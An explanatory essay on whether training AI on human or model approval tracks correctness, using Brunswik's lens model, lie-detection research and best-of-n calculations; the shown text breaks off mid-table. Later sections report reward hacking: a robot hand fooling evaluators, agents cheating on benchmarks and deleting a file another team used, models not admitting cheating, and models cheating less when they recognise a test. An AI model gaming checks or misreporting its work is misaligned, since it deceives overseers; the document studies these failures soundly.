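# When optimizing for apparent correctness stops tracking truth

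## How a judge infers correctness from cues

Many AI systems, including chatbots, learn from approval. A judge, who may be a paid rater, a user or another model, decides whether an output is correct or good, and training then makes similar outputs more frequent if the judge approves. The judge usually can't observe directly whether an answer is true or a task was done, and so infers it from cues such as a quotation that matches its source, the length of the answer or a confident tone. As long as these cues accompany correctness, training on approval tends to produce accurate answers, but when they don't, it can produce answers that merely look accurate.

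In an early case from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball, so they gave good marks to the wrong behavior. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

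These evaluators wanted the right things. Lang and Forré formally separate what an evaluator values from what the evaluator believes. They treat the worth of a behavior as a sum over features, in which each feature counts for how far it is present times how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, except that it uses how far the evaluator *believes* each feature to be present. In the robot hand example, the evaluators were right to value "ball grasped" but wrongly believed that the hand had grasped the ball. A better view fixed that, but it is not always enough. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator may have every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

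Approval also worked well in the same project. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers found the result more elegant than what they got from a reward formula they had spent two hours writing by hand. A backflip is easier to recognize on video than whether a gripper has closed around a ball, which is hard to judge from one camera angle.

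### Training on approval

Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some early projects let raters mark how much better it was on an eight-point scale, but still reduced these ratings to which answer was better before training.

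Next the developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model, adapted so that it returns a single number for any prompt and answer. In the standard version, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

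Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 in A's favor gives about .88. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model in training, writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. No human needs to read these answers. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and the policy already has many abilities worth keeping, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximizes

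average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that established this recipe, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

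Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The model draws n answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is useful for experiments because a researcher can select harder on the judge's scores just by raising n, without changing the model. Lambert mentions that related techniques are used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query.

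RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem, but they still use RLHF for the many requests that have no such check. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in an RLHF comparison is often only better than the alternative, not correct. Both answers may be right, or both wrong. If they are equally right or equally wrong, the judge has to choose on some other basis, perhaps clarity, tone or length, and the reward model learns from that choice too.

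### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge an object's size or distance from imperfect cues, such as its color, its clarity and its image on the retina. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace his model to an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. The model pictures a lens made up of a row of cues, with the thing the judge wants to know, called the criterion, on one side and the judgment on the other. Lines connect each cue to both sides. In approval training, the criterion is correctness, as settled by the best check available, and the judgment is approval.

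Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical work in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. A judge's achievement, written r_a, is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the criterion, here the IQ scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. The median achievement across the ten psychologists was .47.

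A cue's validity is its correlation with the criterion, and its utilization is its correlation with the judge's verdicts. In research on lie detection, the criterion is whether a speaker is lying, and one much-studied cue is the number of details in the story. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, report a validity of −.20 for this cue, since liars offer somewhat fewer details, and a utilization of −.37, since people suspect a speaker whose story has few details. Both correlations are negative, so judges are right to use the cue.

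The larger utilization figure does not imply that the judge relies too much on the cue. Utilization measures how regularly the verdict follows the cue. A judge with only one weak cue should follow it every time, so utilization would be perfect even though achievement would still be poor.

(Brunswik's own name for a cue's validity was "ecological validity". Many readers will know the phrase in a different sense, for whether an experimental finding holds outside the laboratory. According to the article *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, that second sense comes from Martin Orne.)

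Real judges use several cues at once, and for that case there is an equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, credit its usual form to a 1964 paper by Tucker:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

To compute the terms, a researcher needs a set of answers and, for each answer, its cues, its correctness, and the judge's verdict. The researcher fits one linear regression that predicts correctness from the cues and another that predicts the verdict from the same cues.

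R_e, or predictability, is the correlation between actual correctness and the first regression's predictions. It measures how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts correctness. It is a property of the answers, so a judge can't raise it by being more careful.

Consistency, R_s, is the correlation between the actual verdicts and the second regression's predictions. People often give different verdicts when they see the same cues twice, which lowers R_s.

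G, called matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It equals 1 when the judge, apart from any inconsistency, gives the cues the same relative weights as the best prediction of correctness does.

C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. It measures agreement between judge and truth that the linear cue models miss. For example, a rater may notice a feature that the researcher never measured, or may use a measured one nonlinearly, trusting medium-length answers but distrusting very short and very long ones. If the unmeasured feature or the nonlinear pattern also tracks correctness, C is positive.

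The equation holds for any such data set by construction. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder. Because both regressions use the same cues, neither remainder correlates with either predicted part. If correctness and verdicts both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the remainders have √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). The covariance of correctness and verdicts is therefore the covariance of the predicted parts, which is the first product in the equation, plus the covariance of the remainders, which is the second.

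When C is zero, achievement is the product of the other three terms. Training a rater to weight the right features can improve G and may improve R_s, but if R_e is .3, achievement can reach at most .3.

### How well people usually do

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model studies published between 1954 and 2006. Their working paper covers 78 papers with 259 task environments (each roughly one judgment task under one set of conditions) and almost 320,000 judgments. The averages were .55 for achievement, .81 for matching, .79 for predictability, .80 for consistency and .05 for C. The version they published in 2008 has almost the same figures.

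Putting those averages into the equation gives about .53 rather than .55. The equation holds within each data set but need not hold for the averages, for two reasons. Some studies did not report every term, so the average for achievement covers 259 environments and the average for C only 246. Also, across studies, judges who match the environment well tend to be more consistent (the correlation is .42), so the average of the product differs from the product of the averages.

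An achievement of .55 suggests that people read cues reasonably well when the cues are good. Across the environments, achievement correlated most strongly with matching (.77), followed by consistency (.52) and predictability (.40). Poor judgment may therefore come mainly from weighting the cues wrongly, but this evidence is limited because most of the studies took place in laboratories, often with two or three tidy cues. Matching dropped from .88 to .71 when there were more than three cues. A rater reading a long chatbot answer faces many more than that and has to find them first.

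Two other findings from the analysis are relevant to hiring and training raters. Experts were no more accurate than novices, although they applied their own rules more consistently after accounting for differences between the tasks. The analysis found no gain from telling judges how each case had turned out, but telling them how the cues relate to the criterion improved their use of the cues.

Replacing a judge with a regression fitted to the judge's own verdicts raises estimated accuracy from .55 to .64 on average. The regression weighs cues as the judge usually does, but without the judge's inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only a test on fresh cases could establish the gain. Still, the result is a reason to think that a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. A reward model is a model of judges, though it relies on its own cues to assess answers and so forms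 a second lens behind the first.

### Why lie-catchers fail

Lie detection is a harder test, and in one respect closer to grading AI answers. The judge must decide whether a statement is true from how it looks and sounds, while honest and dishonest speakers both try to seem credible. An earlier meta-analysis of 206 studies, co-written by Bond, found that people are bad at this, averaging 54% correct where guessing gives 50%.

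Hartwig and Bond compare two explanations for why people are bad at detecting lies. People may look for the wrong signs, or they may look for the right ones but find little to see. The first explanation had long been the popular view, and survey evidence supported it. In 51 of 58 countries, the sign of lying that people named most often was avoiding eye contact, which barely predicts lying.

The surveys are limited because people do not know which cues they use. Hartwig and Bond instead computed utilizations from actual verdicts, across 66 cues and 153 samples of speakers. Eye contact had a weak utilization of −.15, while the plausibility of the story (−.47) and the speaker's apparent ambivalence (.49) were much stronger cues. For 57 cues they could also compare utilization with validity. The two correlated at .59, and at .72 when they used only studies that had measured both on the same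 speakers. Judges never relied on a cue that reliably pointed the other way, but they did rely on some with little or no validity. The cue they used most, an impression of competence, had a utilization of −.59 and a validity of −.02, though the validity figure rests on just 90 speakers. A fluent wrong answer from a chatbot may give an impression of competence too.

The typical utilization was also far larger than the typical validity, .25 against .09 in absolute size. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people overestimate how much each cue reveals. But under the lens equation, even a judge who combined the cues perfectly would show utilizations equal to the validities divided by R_e. When the cues are weak, R_e is small, and the utilizations would be several times larger than the validities. The gap is therefore largely to be expected, whatever the judge believes about the cues.

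How weak are they in combination? From 59 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues, Hartwig and Bond estimated predictability at .36. From 30 samples in which researchers had predicted the verdicts, they estimated consistency at .63. Achievement, in correlation terms, was already on record as .21. Dividing .21 by the product of .36 and .63 gives a matching of .93, and so:

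.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

Predictability is the smallest factor, and it would limit even a judge with perfect consistency and perfect matching to an achievement of .36. Perfect matching alone would raise achievement from .21 to about .23, and perfect consistency alone would raise it to about .33. If the cues were instead as informative as in the average study collected by Karelaia and Hogarth, the same judges would reach about .46.

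No study measured the .93. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from the other three numbers, which come from different sets of studies, by assuming that C is zero. As far as they knew, nobody had ever reported C for judgments of deception. In a footnote, they use a range for C from other domains, .02 to .06, which lowers matching to between .73 and .86. Such small values matter because weak cues leave large remainders, and even faint agreement between those remainders accounts for a fair part of an achievement as low as .21. The main conclusion still holds, because even with C at .06, raising matching from .73 to 1 would raise achievement only from .21 to about .27.

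This fits the evidence that training people to detect lies has had small effects or none. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond cite, training people in bogus cues helped slightly, and so did training them in real ones. Changing the situation has worked better. In a staged theft, innocent and guilty participants had all touched a briefcase, and the guilty ones had taken a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the case, everyone gave a plausible explanation and observers could not tell the groups apart. When the interviewer withheld that fact and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, liars often denied having been near it. The second interview gave judges a better cue without making them more skilled at detecting lies, much as adding white lines to the picture did for the evaluators of the robot hand.

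### What the equation leaves out

The method models each judge with a linear regression, but people do not always judge linearly. Brunswik stressed that people swap one cue for another from case to case, depending on which cues are available. A regression with one fixed set of weights per judge cannot represent this swapping, as Karelaia and Hogarth concede. Some of its effect will appear in C, and some will look like inconsistency.

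Utilization is also correlational. A positive utilization for length means that longer answers get more approval, but length may not be the cause. Longer answers may contain more evidence, and the judge may be responding to that. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the length while keeping the evidence the same.

The correlation r_a does not distinguish between accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, although these errors can have very different consequences for training. It also would not change if a judge began to rate every answer two points higher. Studies of AI training therefore often report the false positive rate as well, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

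The most serious limit is that a cue's validity depends on the population of answers being judged. Suppose a judge is grading 100 answers, half of them correct, and that 40 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones contain a quotation from a source. The validity of "contains a quotation" is then .60, and a judge who relies on it will do fairly well. If 40 of the wrong answers in another batch also contain a quotation, the validity falls to zero. The judge's utilization of the cue may not change, because the quotations look the same as before.

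Brunswik drew from this a rule for experimenters, which he called representative design. Hammond's version of it, in *Representative Design* (1998), is that results generalize only to the circumstances or objects that the researcher has sampled. An achievement of .55 describes one judge on one set of answers. It carries over to a new set only if the cues there keep roughly the same relation to correctness, and training a policy on the judge's approval changes which answers the judge will see next.

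## The case that approval tracks truth when the judge can see the evidence

A cue can become less reliable when the answers change, but a developer can also give the judge better cues. When the robot hand fooled its evaluators, the team kept using human feedback and added lines to the scene as a visual cue. People who are optimistic about approval training consider this typical. They think that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, and that the cues people trust in everyday life are mostly reliable. When approval fails to track truth, they suspect that someone withheld evidence from the judge or designed the task badly.

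### Checking and producing

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiments, is the best-known advocate of this view. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, wrote that "evaluation is easier than generation" and called this "a very general principle". He was then at OpenAI, working on training models with human feedback. If he is right, people can train a model on tasks they can't do themselves, as long as they can tell good work from bad. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he narrowed the claim slightly to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

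Some problems in computer science fit the principle well. One is finding a combination of values that makes a logical formula true when the formula has 300 variables, each either true or false. There are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a working one for every such formula. But a computer can check a proposed combination almost at once by putting the values into the formula. Most computer scientists believe that the search is harder than the check, which is the conjecture that P does not equal NP. The check is easy because the answer contains all the evidence the judge needs. If the answer is that no combination works, nobody knows a comparably short check that covers every case.

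Leike finds the same gap outside mathematics. Chess spectators can usually tell who is ahead from the pieces on the board, though few could play as well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. But buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory to find out what is in the pill, and Leike notes that such markets are "often flooded with low quality products". Phone makers and supplement makers both compete for customers' approval, but customers can judge much more of a phone's quality for themselves. The two markets are also regulated differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

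He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because two committees that are both swayed by polished writing will agree on the wrong papers.

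Leike himself lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is genuine. Code is harder to check if the judge can't run it, and a judge who suspects it is malicious may not dare to run it. He also warns that answers built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He wrote of OpenAI's own use of human preferences, "At some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators". He claims only that imperfect measures can be "still useful to optimize for a while".

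Leike would have the judge reject an answer that may be right but that nobody can check. Suppose a model writes a program that relies on a certain large number being prime, and the model can reliably guess this but can't give any evidence. An assistant model can point out the missing evidence, and the judge then rejects the program, whether or not the guess was right. This keeps the false positive rate down but discards some correct work. Training therefore favors answers that come with evidence.

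The assistant model helps the judge find problems they would have missed. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, even though the task was not hard for them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, presents this as a common theme of scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI. The human does the easier job of evaluating, and AI assistance makes that job easier still.

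### Ease of processing as a cue to truth

Checking takes effort, and people often go by impressions instead. Psychologists have for decades studied one such impression, processing fluency, which is the felt ease with which a person takes in a statement. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) traces the research to a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". In a later session they rated a set of forty that included twenty repeats, and they gave the repeats higher ratings than the new statements. Other ways of making a statement easy to process can have the same effect. People were more likely to believe "Osorno is in Chile" when the words stood out strongly from the background, and to believe an aphorism when it rhymed.

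Reber and Unkelbach argue that the habit behind this apparent error is reasonable, even though the contrast of the lettering has nothing to do with where Osorno is. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields enough true beliefs, and they count better than chance as enough. Repetition makes statements feel fluent, so a person is more likely to have met a fluent statement before. If most of the statements a person has met are true, fluency is a sign of truth.

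Suppose a test contains 100 true statements and 100 false ones. The reader has already seen 60 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones, and only those feel fluent. A reader who accepts the fluent statements and rejects the rest correctly accepts 60 true statements and correctly rejects 80 false ones, for a score of 140 out of 200, or 70%. The validity of fluency, meaning its correlation with truth, is .41. If the reader had seen 40 true and 40 false statements instead, the same rule would get 50% right, no better than guessing.

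If people trust fluency because it usually accompanies truth, they should stop trusting it where it accompanies falsehood. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. Participants first read statements known to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h", in colors that made them easy or hard to read. Some participants saw true statements in the easy colors and false ones in the hard colors, and for the others he reversed the pairing. Everybody then judged obscure statements, such as whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilization. Participants who had learned that easy meant true were more likely to believe the easy-to-read statements, as people usually are, while those who had learned that easy meant false were more likely to believe the hard-to-read ones.

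The reversal even appeared when Unkelbach varied contrast during training but repetition during the test. Later experiments have not always found this transfer. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports that experiments varying visual contrast have given mixed results, while the effect of repetition is very robust. Other evidence supports the broader idea that people learn what familiarity means. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true, which would be odd if people simply approved of whatever was easy to process.

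This is encouraging for approval training, because it implies that a rater's bias toward trusting smooth prose can change. But Unkelbach's participants knew which of the training statements were true, and color perfectly predicted truth. A rater who never learns which chatbot answers were wrong doesn't get that feedback. Warnings may not be enough either. In a 1992 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Begg and colleagues told participants that everything a certain speaker said was false. Participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard. And if a language model writes its right and wrong answers in equally smooth prose, fluency can't help the judge tell them apart, so the judge needs other cues.

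### How much selection on approval improves the answers

Suppose, then, that the judge does have cues that work. Best-of-n sampling makes it possible to calculate how much correctness improves.

Let X be how correct an answer is, on a graded scale such as the number of its claims that hold up, and let Y be the judge's approval. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r_a, the judge's achievement. Then

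X = r_a × Y + √(1 − r_a²) × Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of Y. It stands for the part of correctness that the judge's verdict does not reflect. The judge picks the answer with the highest Y. Because Z is independent of Y, this choice leaves the average of Z at zero, and so

expected correctness of the chosen answer = r_a × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. It is also the expected approval of the chosen answer. The table uses two values of r_a that have already come up: .55, the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found across many kinds of judgment, and .21, the figure for lie detection. All gains are in standard deviations.

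| Answers drawn (n) | Gain in approval | Gain in correctness, r_a = .55 | Gain in correctness, r_a = .21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.78 | 0.68 |

Correctness keeps rising as n grows, even with the poor judge, but approval rises faster. Someone who took the approval score at face value would overestimate the gain in correctness almost twofold at r_a = .55 and almost fivefold at .21. This is regression to the mean, since the winning answer scored well partly because it was good and partly because it happened to appeal to the judge. A developer who knows r_a can correct for this by multiplying the approval gain by r_a.

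The improvement also holds only on average. With 16 answers to choose from, the chosen one is less correct than the average answer about 14% of the time when r_a = .55 and about 35% of the time when r_a = .21.

A better judge can raise correctness as much as many more samples would. Choosing among 6 answers at r_a = .55 raises correctness by 0.70, slightly more than choosing among 1,000 at r_a = .21. This is a strong reason to work on improving what the judge can see.

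Reinforcement learning behaves similarly in this model. If the reward is Y, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β × KL is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(Y/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. For a normal distribution, this raises average approval by 1/β and average correctness by r_a/β, and leaves the spread of approval unchanged. Lowering the penalty β therefore raises correctness, but again raises approval more.

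The exact figures require average correctness to rise in a straight line with approval, including at scores so high that the judge has rarely given them. The weaker conclusion, that correctness keeps rising, requires only that answers with higher approval are on average more correct all the way up the scale. That can be true even when X isn't normal, as when answers are simply right or wrong.

The other assumptions are harder to do without. The n answers have to be independent draws from one fixed population, so that selection only picks among answers the model would have given anyway. The correlation r_a also has to hold among answers to the same prompt, but the figures of .55 and .21 mostly describe judgments of different cases, such as different patients or speakers. A judge who can tell easy questions from hard ones may show a good correlation across questions and still be unable to pick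 the right answer to any one of them. Critics of approval training mainly doubt the assumptions of a straight line and a fixed population, because they expect optimization to violate both.

### What has happened in practice

The early results were favorable. According to Leike, training InstructGPT on human feedback raised its human preference scores as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have. Preference scores measure approval, so they may overstate the gain in correctness, but OpenAI also reported gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can check a summary against the text, so an optimist would expect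 approval to track truth on such tasks. However, InstructGPT had also learned from example answers written by people, so a comparison with GPT-3 does not separate the effect of those examples from the effect of approval.

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about reward hacking by agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent reward hacks when it gets the score without doing the job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests agents for this. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

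Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and that of Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

These numbers make it hard to argue that modern training inevitably produces agents that cheat a lot, but they don't show that approval training made models more accurate. Gray Swan measures cheating, which is only one way of being wrong, and its test doesn't isolate which part of a model's training kept the rate low. The headline comparison is also between models from rival companies rather than between older and newer models. The closest to a before-and-after comparison is the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus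 5.5, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

An earlier test found a similar spread between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero on automatic checks, not human preferences, so the worst result isn't evidence against human approval in particular.

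Other tests have had worse results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognizing a test. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment with a tempting shortcut and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative and says it took a couple of days.

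The same post shows that a judge can miss available evidence by skimming. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its solutions sounded fine. A closer look showed that the numbers in that account differed from the numbers in the code.

### Loopholes, evidence and time

Optimists would blame many of the remaining failures on how developers set up the tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, discusses reward hacking in terms of "task loopholes", which a developer can look for and close. Checking can also catch agents that exploit these loopholes. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, either by writing the expected test results into the program or by editing the test files. A language model judge was highly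 effective at spotting this in unambiguous cases, and tests hidden from the agent added very little. The judge's performance on ambiguous cases matters more, since those are the ones in which a wrong answer looks right. Optimists can also point to a failed replication of an experiment in which approval training had seemed to make wrong answers more convincing.

If the optimists are right, judges should make fewer mistakes as they get more evidence and more time. A source text, a test run or a list of possible flaws gives the judge more valid cues and so raises predictability. Extra time helps the judge find those cues and weigh them consistently. Researchers can test this by giving the same answers to judges who differ only in what they can see and how long they have, then comparing false positive rates. Some failures would remain, such as Lang and Forré's evaluator who has the whole proof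 but can't follow it. In those cases, Leike would use AI assistance or reject the answer. It would be a much bigger problem for the optimists if training on approval made wrong answers harder to catch even for competent judges with full evidence and plenty of time.

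## The case that optimization destroys the cues it relies on

The best-of-n calculation treated the answers as fixed, so the cues stayed equally informative. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes and favors any change that wins approval, whether or not the answers become more correct. Critics of approval training expect the cues that initially made approval a good guide to correctness to become uninformative as training continues.

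Many of them cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game that gave points for collecting bonus items. The agent learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the course. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses this case to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. The boat agent had no concept of a reward or of tricking anyone, so the critics' argument doesn't depend on models that scheme.

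Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to the summary of his and his host Geoffrey Hinton's remarks in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), RLHF rewards a model for a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and increasingly complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's forecast also depends on how fast he expects AI to improve and how badly he thinks the labs protect their models, so it does not measure how much approval training distorts answers. The claim that rewarding high scores differs from teaching a model to help is narrower and easier to examine.

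### When raising a proxy is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked how good a proxy, or stand-in for the true reward, must be before it is safe to optimize. In approval training, the proxy is the judge's score. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

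In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot follows a fixed plan for which rooms to clean. This proxy is unhackable, because a plan that cleans more of the rewarded rooms always leaves at least as many rooms clean overall. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

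Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and gives the owner one clean room. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores only 0.5, but gives the owner 1.5 clean rooms on average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. The result is relevant to language models because they choose words at random according to probabilities, and no reward model is likely to rank every possible policy correctly.

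But the theorem is about what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other. They also note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. To show that approval training will go wrong in practice, critics need to explain why training would tend to find the bad changes.

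### Cheap cues move first

One reason is that some cues are easier to improve than others. Suppose a judge's approval depends equally on evidence and style. Let e be the improvement in evidence over the starting model and s the improvement in style:

approval gained = 0.5e + 0.5s

cost of the change = 4e²/2 + s²/2

The cost stands for whatever makes change difficult, such as the number of training steps or the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because the terms are squared, each further improvement adds more to the cost than the last. The factor of 4 means that evidence adds four times as much to the cost as the same amount of style.

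Training that maximizes approval minus cost will improve each cue until its marginal cost equals its marginal gain in approval, which is 0.5 for both cues. The marginal cost is 4e for evidence and s for style, so e = 0.125 and s = 0.5. Evidence then adds 0.0625 to approval and style adds 0.25. Style accounts for 80% of the approval gained, although the judge gives the two cues equal weight.

The judge could compensate by giving evidence more weight. In this model, a cue's contribution to approval is its weight squared divided by a factor for how hard the cue is to produce. That factor is four times as large for evidence as for style, so evidence would need twice the weight to contribute as much. A judge who sets weights by how well each cue indicated correctness before training would have no reason to do this, because data from that period don't show how hard each cue is to produce.

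Correctness still improves in this example, since the evidence gets a little better. But it may not improve if evidence and style compete, for instance for space in a short answer. If we add a penalty of e × s, so that more style makes evidence harder to provide, the optimum becomes e = 0 and s = 0.5, and all of the approval gained comes from style. If the added penalty is 1.5 × e × s, the optimum is about e = −0.14 and s = 0.71, so the evidence is worse than at the start even though approval is higher.

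Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose work Skalse and colleagues discuss, proved a more extreme version of this. Optimization can push the true reward arbitrarily low if the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter and each further improvement in one feature worsens others by a larger amount.

The effort figures here are invented, and how they compare for a real model is an empirical question. Style plausibly takes less effort in most cases, because a model can adopt a confident tone in any answer but can give good evidence for a claim only if such evidence exists.

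### Manipulation dilutes a cue

Training can also make a cue less informative. Let T be correctness, with a variance of 1, and suppose that before training a cue equals 0.6T plus noise with a variance of 0.64. The cue's total variance is then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its validity is 0.60.

Now suppose training raises the cue by different amounts in different answers. If these amounts have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to correctness, the cue's variance doubles and its validity falls to .60/√2, or .42. If they have a variance of 3, validity falls to .60/√4, or .30. Validity falls because the increases vary, and raising the cue equally in every answer would leave the correlation unchanged.

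The boost may also be larger for wrong answers, because a correct answer often has good evidence and wins approval without much polish, whereas a wrong one may need the polish. Adding −0.8T to the cue represents this. The cue becomes −0.2T plus the original noise, with a variance of .04 + .64 = .68. Its validity is therefore −0.2/√.68, or −.24, so a higher cue value now indicates that an answer is less likely to be correct.

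The last column of this table uses the earlier best-of-n formula, which assumes normal distributions, to calculate the gain when a judge picks the best of 16 answers using only this cue. Gains are in standard deviations.

| What training adds to the cue | Validity | Gain in correctness |
|---|---|---|
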